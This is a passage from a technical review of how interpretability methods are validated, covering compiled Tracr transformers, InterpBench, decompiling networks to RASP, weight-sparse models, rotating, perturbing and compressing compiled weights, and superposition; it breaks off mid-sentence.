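Other methods rely on contrasts between tasks. If O'Neill and Bui had used ordinary inputs as negative examples for the compiled networks, the circuit would have been active in both the positive and negative examples, and their method would have had little difference to detect. This failure would have been a poor reason to reject the method, because a language model performs many tasks and researchers can usually find a prompt that does not activate the circuit.

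Compiled networks also lack calibrated outputs. Conmy and colleagues found that Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities change, was the most robust metric across their tasks. On the Tracr networks they measured the distance between outputs instead, so those tests did not cover the metric they recommend.

Calibration also affects which components a model has. GPT-2 small has "negative name mover" heads, which push against the right name in indirect object identification and probably keep the model from being overconfident. ACDC found them only at very low thresholds, while O'Neill and Bui's method found two. A compiled network doesn't need such heads, so testing a method on one doesn't show whether it can find them.

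Gradient-based methods have trouble with networks whose outputs are exactly right. Suppose a method measures importance by the slope of the squared error (y − t)², where y is the network's output and t is the correct answer. The slope with respect to y is 2(y − t). In the compiled model frac_prevs, y equals t almost exactly, so the slope is close to zero and every component looks unimportant. For a trained network whose output is off by 0.05, the slope is 0.1, which is large enough for the method to use.

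Gupta and colleagues found a related problem with InterpBench, whose networks they retrained by gradient descent until the networks matched the intended circuits perfectly. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the perfect match. They think the small gradients could explain why two gradient-based methods, subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, did worse than ACDC. A version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two activations did about as well as ACDC.

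They also argue that if a method cannot find the circuits in InterpBench, it will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This does not follow if the method failed because the gradients were unusually small.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test on compiled networks is weaker evidence that a method is sound if many unsound methods would also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate methods are sound and that 95% of the sound ones would pass. If 80% of the unsound ones would pass too, a pass raises the chance that a method is sound from 50% to 54%. If only 20% would, a pass raises it to 83%.

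O'Neill and Bui's test on compiled networks is fairly weak, since a rule that is useless on trained models gets a perfect score. ACDC also generally scores at least as well on Tracr networks as on InterpBench's retrained versions of the same programs, which suggests that the tidiness of compiled networks makes circuits easier to find. Lindner and colleagues could accept both points, since they treat compiled networks only as a minimum test.

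The argument is weaker when it only lists ways in which compiled networks are unusual, because a given method may not exploit any of them. ACDC, for example, replaces everything that passes through a connection, so its results don't depend on whether each variable has its own axis, though they do depend on unused connections carrying exactly zero. Critics therefore need to identify the particular kind of tidiness a method depends on. They can do this for ACDC when it replaces values with zeros, for the test of O'Neill and Bui's method and for the decompiler, but they would have to do so again for each new method.

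A method that passes an uninformative test on compiled models may still work on trained ones. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for a varied version of indirect object identification. The circuit reproduced the model's outputs as well as ACDC's did, with 2.65 times fewer connections. This result is better evidence for Edge Pruning than its perfect scores on two compiled networks. But Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Such errors are hard to detect without ground truth.

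Testing only on trained models would therefore bring back the problem compiled networks were meant to solve. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) face the same choice with sparse autoencoders. They doubt that results from toy models with predefined features carry over to real tasks, so they estimate the features of real language models from prompts whose attributes they know. This makes the test more realistic, but the answer key is only approximate. They also use a form of attribution patching to decide where to look for the features, so the answer key depends on a type of method that itself needs validating.

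## The case for compiled models as a minimum test

When Lindner and colleagues introduced the Tracr compiler, they wrote that compiled networks will always be simpler than trained ones, that nobody is likely to compile a full language model, and that findings on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. They also expected compiled networks to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers unusually well. They therefore asked researchers to treat tests on these networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of an interpretability method.

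On this view, a pass may mean little, but a failure can still mean a lot, and the test costs almost nothing.

### What researchers can do with a known program

We know exactly what algorithm a compiled network implements, and the network is often small enough that a researcher can run a method on every possible input. For example, frac_prevs has only 1,364 possible inputs with four letters and at most five positions.

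Knowing the exact answer also helps researchers interpret a method's results. For example, a linear probe for is_x in frac_prevs works perfectly on the first activations, before the MLP layer that computes is_x has run, because the token's identity already contains the same information. A researcher who saw this result on a trained network might conclude that the network had already computed the variable. Because researchers know where frac_prevs computes is_x, they can see that a successful probe does not show where a computation happens. Lindner and colleagues suggest running probes on compiled networks for this kind of reason.

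Testing on compiled models also reveals simple coding mistakes in a tool. If the tool's layer numbers are off by one, it might report the idle first attention layer and the first MLP layer as the circuit in frac_prevs, and the researcher would see at once that something was wrong. The same mistake on GPT-2 small would produce a list of working components, and nothing in it would look odd.

Compiled networks also let researchers change one thing at a time. To study superposition, Lindner and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in the residual stream and tried to keep the program the same. A narrower network trained from scratch could have learned a different algorithm.

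Finally, Lindner and colleagues think compiled networks could give researchers intuition about how transformers could carry out an algorithm, and could provide replacement components for trained networks. In earlier work on a network trained to do modular addition, researchers replaced some components with hand-written versions of what they thought those components computed. The network's performance improved, which is strong evidence for their explanation. A compiler could produce such replacements, although Lindner and colleagues warn that trained networks may use a greater variety of algorithms than one would expect from RASP.

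### Scoring methods without an answer key

Without known answers, researchers have to rely on indirect scores, and these can be high for the wrong reasons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores that researchers commonly use for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

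- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared.

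For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, the units that are supposed to correspond to features. A language model read text on which a latent was active and wrote an explanation of the latent. Using only that explanation, it then judged whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones on which the latent was active. The latent's score is the AUROC of these judgements.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control fell to about chance. Two latents sampled from each of eight layers of the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while five from the control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest model, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, so a check on small models alone would have missed the problem.

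The random networks probably scored well because many of their latents respond to a single token, which is easy to explain. One latent in layer 20 of a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model's explanation was that it represented people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that explanation might think the latent responds to an abstract concept.

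Heap and colleagues could tell the versions apart by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, from 0.01 and 0.05 for the two latents sampled in the first layer to 0.42 and 0.48 in layer 28. In the random models, it stayed low. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. But even a random network passes on some structure from its input, which an autoencoder could describe correctly, so a high average score does not show that the autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

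A random network is in effect a test with a known negative answer, since it has no learned features to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also ran a test with known positive answers. They generated each artificial activation by adding up about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once.

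When every feature was equally common, three of the four types reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good, but they found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. This second result is harder to interpret, because the rarest features appeared only about three times in a million samples and may have been too rare to learn.

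On activations from real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues could not measure this gap directly. There, autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. (*SynthSAEBench*, a larger set of artificial activations, also lets researchers check how many of an autoencoder's latents track different true features.)

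Both studies found problems that the usual scores did not show. This supports the general argument for testing methods against known answers, including artificial ones, although neither study used compiled transformers.

### What a pass and a failure show

In the earlier illustration, half of all methods are sound, and 95% of the sound ones pass a test on compiled networks. If 70% of the unsound ones also pass, then out of 100 sound and 100 unsound methods, 95 sound and 70 unsound ones would pass. A method that passes would therefore have a 95/165 chance of being sound, or about 58%, only slightly above the 50% chance it had before the test. The other 5 sound and 30 unsound methods would fail, so a method that fails would have a 5/35 chance of being sound, or about 14%.

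About one in six methods would fail a test on compiled models, and researchers would have good reason to doubt them. They would learn little about the methods that passed.

Passing on more compiled programs is not necessarily stronger evidence that a method is sound. Ten passes in a row would raise the chance that it is sound to about 95% if the results were independent, but a method that succeeds on one compiled network because the unused weights are exactly zero will succeed on the other nine for the same reason.

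The value of a failure depends on sound methods rarely failing. The table keeps the pass rate for unsound methods at 70% and varies the rate for sound ones:

| Sound methods that pass | Chance of being sound after a pass | Chance of being sound after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 58% | 14% |
| 90% | 56% | 25% |
| 80% | 53% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 42% | 63% |

If sound methods fail the test 10% of the time instead of 5%, a failure is much weaker evidence that a method is unsound. If they fail as often as unsound methods, a failure is no evidence either way, and if they fail more often, it is evidence that the method is sound. This could happen because compiled networks lack some things that sound methods rely on, such as calibrated outputs and inputs that leave the circuit inactive. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might depend on features of real models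 that compiled ones lack, but do not say how often this would happen.

A researcher can estimate how much a failure counts against a particular method by checking whether the test meets the method's assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues generated their data exactly as autoencoders assume, so failing there when the features are equally common is strong evidence against an autoencoder. Failing on frac_prevs is much weaker evidence, because an autoencoder can memorise every combination of letter and position there.

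### From small circuits to large models

Gupta and colleagues claim that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the most advanced language models. This goes further than the minimum-test view, because it assumes that whatever made the method fail in the small network is also present in the large one, and that nothing in the large one makes up for it.

It is reasonable to assume that some methods that fail on a compiled model will also fail on a trained one. If a method cannot trace a variable through two attention heads in a four-layer network, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so in a network with a hundred layers. The assumption is less reasonable when the failure is caused by something peculiar to the test network, such as the very small gradients in InterpBench.

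In Heap and colleagues' study, the AUROC for automatic explanations generally rose with model size, so a method based on such explanations could look worse on a small model than on a large one. But the AUROC also rose for random networks, so the increase may not mean that the explanations of learned features improved. To predict whether a method that fails on a small model will also fail on a large one, a researcher needs to know why it failed. This is at least fairly easy to investigate on a compiled network, because every intermediate value is known.

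### RASP programs inside trained networks

An interpretability method's failures on compiled networks would matter more if trained networks ran similar programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found that some small trained transformers do. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. They used ordinary training, with nothing to push the networks towards RASP.

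To recover a program, the method first rewrites the whole network in a variant of RASP, with separate variables for the different paths that information can take through the attention heads. This rewriting is exact if a fixed linear map can replace layer normalisation. The resulting program can be very large, so the method then deletes every part that hardly affects the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the same token". The result counts as a success if the short program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

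The method's success depended on whether a network generalised to longer inputs. The researchers trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Networks generalised on eight algorithmic tasks, and the method recovered a program for all eight. Networks also generalised on 14 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of them. It failed on all six tasks and languages where no network generalised.

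One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The recovered program computes each letter's share of the letters seen so far and outputs the one with the largest share, which amounts to running frac_prevs for every letter at once. In this case, a larger network did not have a more complicated algorithm. The researchers obtained equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer network and a four-layer one, although the initial rewritings had 56 and 16,201,616 lines respectively.

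The trained network's sorting program is less like the one that Lindner and colleagues compiled. The compiled network counts how many numbers are smaller than each number to find its position in the sorted list, then moves it there. The trained network writes the sorted list one number at a time. At each step it attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the last one it wrote, and less to those further above it. The different output format may explain part of the difference. But the trained network also uses graded attention, which Tracr's all-or-nothing selectors cannot express. Huang and colleagues could describe it only because their variant of RASP allows arbitrary attention scores.

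These results are good evidence that ordinary training can produce short, program-like algorithms. They give almost no information about whether trained networks store variables as neatly as compiled ones do, because the rewriting absorbs the embeddings and weight matrices into the program's operations. Two networks that store the same variables in different directions can therefore have the same program. A method that works only when each variable has its own axis could still fail on all of these trained networks.

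Huang and colleagues also think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program. Language models may contain smaller programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but the researchers have not tested this. Nobody independently knows the correct programs for the networks they decompiled. Matching a network's outputs is strong support for a recovered program, but a different program could match them too. A compiled network would be a natural minimum test for the decompiler because its program is already known.

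### Training with mostly zero weights

Other researchers have made trained networks tidier by changing the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Gradient descent still determined which weights remained and what they computed.

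For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

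The circuit for closing nested lists has a step very similar to frac_prevs. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists. For example, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 100 tokens they average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket in 10 tokens. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

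This suggests that the dense models use a similar algorithm, although they could also fail on long lists for other reasons. A more direct experiment used learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. When the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and mapped the change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same approach had a weaker effect on a second task.

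The sparse models provide some evidence that dense models run simple algorithms on simple tasks. They are much weaker evidence that dense models represent variables simply, since the researchers imposed the sparsity. Even so, the sparse models were less tidy than compiled ones. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, and some units carried information in how strongly they were active as well as in whether they were.

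*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers had explanations that held up individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the critics of compiled networks on representation, because a method that reads individual weights could do well on a compiled or sparse network but explain few of the weights in a dense one.

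Sparse training also takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and they have had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Another drawback of using these models as test cases is that nobody wrote their algorithms in advance. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and if a new method gave a different result, that result might be the correct one.

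## Rotating, perturbing and compressing compiled weights

Weight-sparse training makes a learned network tidier. Researchers can also start from compiled weights, whose algorithm is known, and make them less tidy by rotating them, adding noise or compressing them. Stronger changes remove more of the compiler's tidiness, but they are also more likely to leave a network that the known algorithm no longer describes correctly.

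### Rotation

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that the variables no longer line up with the coordinate axes. They did not test this, but its effect can be derived algebraically.

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity. If a component f reads the stream h and writes f(h), replace it with

f̃(h) = R f(Rᵀh).

The new component undoes the rotation, performs the old computation and rotates the result. These steps need no extra layers, because R can be multiplied into the existing weights. For example, W_QK becomes R W_QK Rᵀ, and the attention scores do not change:

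(Rq)ᵀ (R W_QK Rᵀ) (Rk) = qᵀ W_QK k.

If the embedding is multiplied by R too, the new stream is R times the old one at every layer. The final readout undoes the rotation, so the two networks have identical outputs.

The original and rotated networks also respond identically when a researcher intervenes on a whole component. Replacing a component's output with v in the original network corresponds to replacing it with Rv in the rotated one. The researcher doesn't need to know R to do this, because zero stays zero, the average of the rotated outputs is R times the original average, and the output on another input is R times the original output on that input. ACDC relies on such replacements, so it should return the same circuit at any given threshold, apart from rounding error. Its perfect scores when outputs are replaced with zeros and its poor score on list reversal would both stay the same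 after rotation.

(The argument relies on Tracr leaving out layer normalisation. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and then usually rescales each coordinate separately, so it does depend on the axes.)

Rotation hinders methods that read one coordinate at a time. At the last position of the input x, a, c, x, the frac_prevs network ends with 1 in the is_x dimension and 1/2 in the frac_prevs dimension. Rotating these two dimensions by 45 degrees gives coordinates of about 0.35 and 1.06, neither of which corresponds to a variable in the program. Setting the 0.35 to zero has the same effect as setting both variables to 0.75, so the network outputs 0.75 instead of 0.5.

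Rotation doesn't hinder a linear probe, which can learn a rotated direction as easily as an axis. It doesn't affect a typical sparse autoencoder either, because the autoencoder's penalty doesn't depend on the axes. After rotation, the autoencoder could still memorise combinations of letter and position.

A random rotation would fill in almost all of the 180 zeros in the attention matrix of frac_prevs but leave its rank at 6. The rotation would probably defeat the decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained to read weights directly, unless its training data included rotated networks. Baker's master's thesis on a similar decompiler, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), proposed adding reshuffled copies of each network to the training data, but Baker knew of no way to reshuffle a transformer. One way would be to reorder the dimensions of the residual stream, which is a simple orthogonal change.

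Some results depend on the choice of axes in less obvious ways. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". For four intermediate computations, Lžičař tested which pairs of directions in the residual stream could reproduce the effect of ablating the compiler's own pair when each direction could only be scaled separately. The compiler's pair reproduced the effect exactly on held-out inputs, while the best of 500 random pairs had relative errors of 0.009 to 0.058. When the two directions in a pair could also mix, the compiler's pair no longer stood out in three of the four cases. Its advantage in those cases depended on treating two particular axes as separate, and someone studying a rotated network would not know which axes those were.

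Rotating the residual stream does not change the activations of the hidden neurons in the MLP layers. A neuron that fires only for "c at position 2" still does so, because its input weights undo the rotation. The hidden layer cannot be rotated in the same way, because its neurons typically apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

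Rotation preserves the whole answer key, since anyone who knows the rotation R can apply it to the compiler's labels too. But it doesn't address the objections that compiled transformers have idle components, single-meaning neurons and no backups.

### Noise

Random noise in the weights would remove the exact zeros. Idle layers would then write something to the residual stream, so a method could no longer find the circuit just by checking for non-zero output. But no published study appears to have added noise to compiled transformers to make them more realistic.

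In the closest work, Baker added Gaussian noise to compiled weights to stop the decompiler from memorising examples. Only the copies that the decompiler read in training had noise added, and those noisy networks never had to run. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) needed 100 variants of each of six hand-written RASP transformers, which check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They made the variants with the training technique behind InterpBench rather than by perturbing the weights.

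One difficulty is that compiled attention is very sensitive to noise. Before scaling, the attention matrix gives every selected key a score of 1. Suppose noise makes the entries for two selected keys differ by 0.01. Tracr multiplies the matrix by 100, so the scores now differ by 1, and softmax gives the favoured key

e¹ / (e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.73

of the weight, leaving 0.27 for the other. In frac_prevs, the head at the "a" in x, a, c, x should split its weight equally between the "x" and the "a" and output 0.5. The table shows what happens if noise favours the "x":

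| Difference before scaling | Difference after scaling | Weight on "x" and "a" | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 52% and 48% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 73% and 27% | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 99% and 1% | 0.99 |

Very small noise in the matrix entries can produce a score difference of 0.01. Each score is a sum of several entries, and 15 entries affect the difference between these two keys' scores. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0026 in each entry would give that difference a standard deviation of about 0.01.

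A head that picks a single position would keep working under noise of this size, because a selected key starts 100 points ahead of an unselected one after scaling, and a shift of one point makes no practical difference. Heads that average or count would fail. For example, Tracr counts three selected positions by giving the opening marker 1/4 of the attention. If noise raises the marker's score by 0.01 before scaling, or one point after scaling, its share becomes e/(e + 3), or about 0.48. That is closest to 1/2, which stands for a count of one.

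A smaller scaling factor would help. With a factor of 10, a difference of 0.01 would split the attention 52% to 48%, and an unselected key would still get only about 1/22,000 as much weight as a selected one. A researcher could also fine-tune the noisy network until it worked again, but would then have to check that gradient descent had not changed the algorithm.

Even without fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights makes the known circuit less clear-cut. An idle layer with small random weights affects the output a little, so components outside the circuit no longer have zero effect. This is more realistic, and it means a discovery method needs a sensible threshold. But with enough noise, an idle layer could matter as much as a working one, and the program would no longer describe the network.

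Random noise is also a poor imitation of superposition. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, reading the second gives −0.5, and a ReLU removes this error. Random noise of the same size would be positive about half the time, and the ReLU would let those positive values through. Training can also reduce the harm from interference by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, whereas random noise doesn't depend on which features occur together.

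Interference carries information about the features that cause it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that one type of sparse autoencoder uses this information to reconstruct activations more accurately without learning the true features. Independent noise contains no such information, so a test that uses noise in place of superposition would not detect this failure.

### Tracr's compression method

Compression makes features overlap by giving them fewer dimensions. Lindner and colleagues describe compression as a more comprehensive remedy than rotation and tried it on two programs.

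Let D be the width of the compiled residual stream and d the smaller, compressed width. Every layer uses the same D × d matrix W to convert between the two. When a layer writes a vector x, the network stores Wᵀx, which has d numbers. When a later layer reads the stream, W expands the stored vector back to D numbers, so the layer receives WWᵀx instead of x.

Each row of W is the direction that stores one of the original features, and each entry of WWᵀ is the overlap between two of these directions. If W were square and orthogonal, WWᵀ would be the identity and compression would be a rotation. When d is smaller than D, WWᵀ cannot be the identity, so some features have to overlap or disappear.

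Lindner and colleagues froze all the other weights and trained only W, by gradient descent, to minimise the average over inputs of

L_out + L_layer, with L_layer = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖².

L_out compares the compressed network's final output with the compiled network's, using cross-entropy for labels and squared error for numbers. L_layer is meant to make the compressed network follow the same steps as the compiled one. In this term, hᵢ(x) is what layer i writes in the compiled network and ĥᵢ(x) is what it writes in the compressed one, both at the full width D. The two terms had equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results. Each run took 300,000 training steps, or one to four hours on two CPU cores.

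They could have given each layer its own matrix or trained the other weights too. They note that this might have made the networks more realistic but given less assurance that they still ran the original program.

Baker had to rebuild the method because the original code was not public, and found that L_layer was not enough by itself. On randomly generated programs, with the stream compressed to half its width, the compressed networks matched the originals' outputs only about 70% of the time on average, and many never matched them. Adding L_out raised the average to 97.8%. In one example, W had discarded the dimensions that held the program's final answer. L_layer did not penalise this, because no later layer read those dimensions.

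### Compressing frac_prevs

Lindner and colleagues compressed frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. With fewer than 6 dimensions, it got worse.

In a version with 8 dimensions, three variables that the program needs (the code for the letter x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly got their own dimensions in W. W dropped the codes for a, b and c, because the program only needs to know whether a letter is x. It stored the five position codes in overlapping directions, which fits earlier work on superposition, since no token has two positions at once. The directions for is_x and the letter x also partly overlapped, probably because the two variables carry almost the same information.

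For comparison, they compressed the same network with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. PCA did not separate the features that the program needs from those it does not. If all letters are equally common, the code for "a" varies as much as the code for "x", so PCA cannot single out "x" as the only letter that matters to the program.

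A compressed frac_prevs is a better test of probes than the original because some variables now interfere with each other. The answer key needs a small correction because a probe for the letter "a" should now fail. The program's three lines still seem to describe the computation.

A network trained on frac_prevs from scratch may not be this crowded. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the effective number of features in a network from sparse autoencoder activations. On algorithmic tasks, it found about as many effective features as neurons, which implies very little superposition. Compressing a small compiled network may therefore make it more like a language model than like a small trained network.

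### Compressing sort_unique

The second program, sort_unique, is the sorting program that works out each number's target position and then moves the number there.

The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers did not output the same vectors as the original layers. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees.

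Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network appeared to store as a single number instead of a one-hot code. It did this even though L_layer penalised any departure from the original layer outputs and training could change only W.

The compiler's labels are therefore no longer a reliable answer key. An interpretability method would be scored as wrong if it reported that the network stores target positions as single numbers, which is probably true, and as right if it reported a one-hot code. Correcting the labels requires working out what the compressed network does. Lindner and colleagues did this by looking at average layer outputs, which is the kind of interpretation that the answer key was supposed to check.

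This matters less for circuit discovery. If the same layers still compute the target positions and move the numbers, a list of the circuit's components would still be correct, however the network encodes the positions and numbers. An interchange intervention could test this by pasting in the target positions from another input list and checking whether the numbers move accordingly. Lindner and colleagues compared layer outputs instead, and a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show whether the layers still do the same jobs.

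Baker compressed about 150,000 programs and dealt with the problem by keeping only compressed networks that matched the original's outputs at least 90% of the time and had a total loss of no more than 0.05. The loss limit was needed because many of the random programs give the same answer to every input, so a network could match their outputs without following their steps. Both limits were somewhat arbitrary, and neither guarantees that a network uses the compiler's encoding.

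### What compression leaves unchanged

Baker also showed that W can be multiplied into the other weights, just as R can. The result is an ordinary, narrower transformer with no separate compression step, and its weight matrices have far fewer zeros than those the compiler produces.

But Gupta and colleagues object that this kind of compression does not change the network's structure, and that components that are completely zero stay zero. An idle layer writes a vector of zeros, and Wᵀ times zero is still zero. In the compressed frac_prevs, selecting every component with non-zero output would still get an AUROC of 1.0. Neither rotation nor compression removes this shortcut, which is the one that worried critics most. Gupta and colleagues instead train new networks with SIIT.

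Compression also keeps the factor of 100 in the attention scores and the single component for each operation. It adds no backups.

Compression may still make weights harder to read. Baker trained separate decompilers on three kinds of network. They predicted 73% of program tokens correctly on compiled networks, 66% on compressed ones and 60% on networks of the same compressed shape whose weights were all trained from scratch to imitate the compiled layers. The decline fits the idea that decompilers rely on the tidy structure of compiled weights. But a shortage of data could explain much of it, because there were only 71,000 programs for the fully trained networks, against 150,000 for the compressed ones, and the decompilers overfitted on both. Every decompiler reproduced fewer than 1% of programs exactly.

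### Storing features and computing with them

Tracr's compression affects how a network stores features, but it does not produce computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that such computation is possible by constructing a one-layer MLP that approximately computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features (4,950 pairs for 100 features).

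Compiled weights can only be compressed so far. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. For 10,000 features, ignoring constant factors, these bounds do not rule out a network with a few hundred neurons, but the network would need more parameters than features.

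The neurons in a compressed Tracr network don't share work in this way, because the hidden layers keep their full width and frozen weights. A lookup table for 20 letter-position pairs still has 20 hidden neurons, one for each pair, although their inputs are now slightly distorted. To make the neurons share work, a researcher would have to narrow the hidden layers and retrain them.

It is easy to misjudge whether such a network has learned to share neurons among functions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of "compressed computation" in which a layer of 50 neurons seemed to share the work of computing 100 functions, each the ReLU of one input. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) re-examined the model and found that the layer was instead benefiting from mixed inputs.

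The natural comparison is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. Non-zero inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so ignoring a function costs an average squared error of

½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.167,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. Half the functions have this error and the other half have none, which gives an average of 0.083. The toy model's error was lower than this.

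The explanation lay in how the model stored its inputs. Its task was to output x + ReLU(x), with a residual connection to carry x past the neurons. But the model stored the 100 inputs along random directions that overlapped slightly, so the residual connection returned a slightly mixed version, x − Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. To make up the difference, the neurons had to produce

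ReLU(x) + Mx.

The advantage came from the extra term. When Bhagat and colleagues trained the neurons on ReLU(x) alone, the error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. With random mixing matrices, the error fell as the mixing got stronger, up to a point. To test whether the mixing had only helped the network find a good solution during training, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its error immediately rose back to that of the simple 50-function solution.

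They also found that the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 or so most important directions of M. Weights derived from M alone, without training, also beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did. They have not fully worked out the trained network's mechanism.

The same confusion could arise with a compressed Tracr network, whose layers receive WWᵀx instead of x, which also mixes the features. If someone narrowed the hidden layers and retrained them, the error could be lower than expected because the layers partly undo this mixing rather than because they share computation. Training a second network without the mixing, as Bhagat and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

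The choice of loss also affects whether a network learns to compute in superposition. A reader commenting on the 2025 version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* pointed out that this means doing many things at low precision, which squared error does little to encourage. Suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and miss another by 2, or miss both by √2. The total squared error is 4 either way. With the fourth power of the error, the totals are 16 and 8, so the network does better by spreading its errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) credits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim with the experiment in which this heavier penalty on large errors got the toy model's neurons to share computation. Tracr's L_layer uses squared error, so narrowing a compiled network's hidden layers with the same loss might only produce a network that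 computes some of its functions well and ignores the others.

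## Training new networks to follow a known circuit

Rotation, noise and compression all start from the compiler's weights. Gupta and colleagues keep only the circuit and train a new network by gradient descent from random starting weights. They add terms to the loss that push the network to do the task with the components they have chosen. In their view, the resulting model has a known circuit, as a compiled model does, but its weights are like those of a naturally trained one.

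### Interchange intervention training

Their method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT). Geiger, Wu and colleagues originally introduced IIT in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) to help networks generalise better by training them to follow a procedure that people already understood.

IIT needs a program with named variables and a network to train. The researcher first decides which part of the network should carry each variable. A training step then goes like this:

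1. Choose two inputs, the base and the source, and one of the program's variables.
2. Run the program on the source and record the variable's value.
3. Run the program on the base with that value pasted in. The result is the target.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activation of the part that should carry the variable.
5. Run the network on the base with that activation pasted in.
6. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target.

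In the earlier frac_prevs example, the base was x, a, c, x and the source was a, a, c, x. Pasting the source's is_x into the base run gave 0, 0, 0, 1/4. IIT trains the new network to output these numbers when its first MLP layer's activations come from the source. Ordinary training would only teach it the usual answers for the base.

A network can get every answer right and still fail this kind of test. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "A and B", where true is 1 and false is 0. It has two hidden values,

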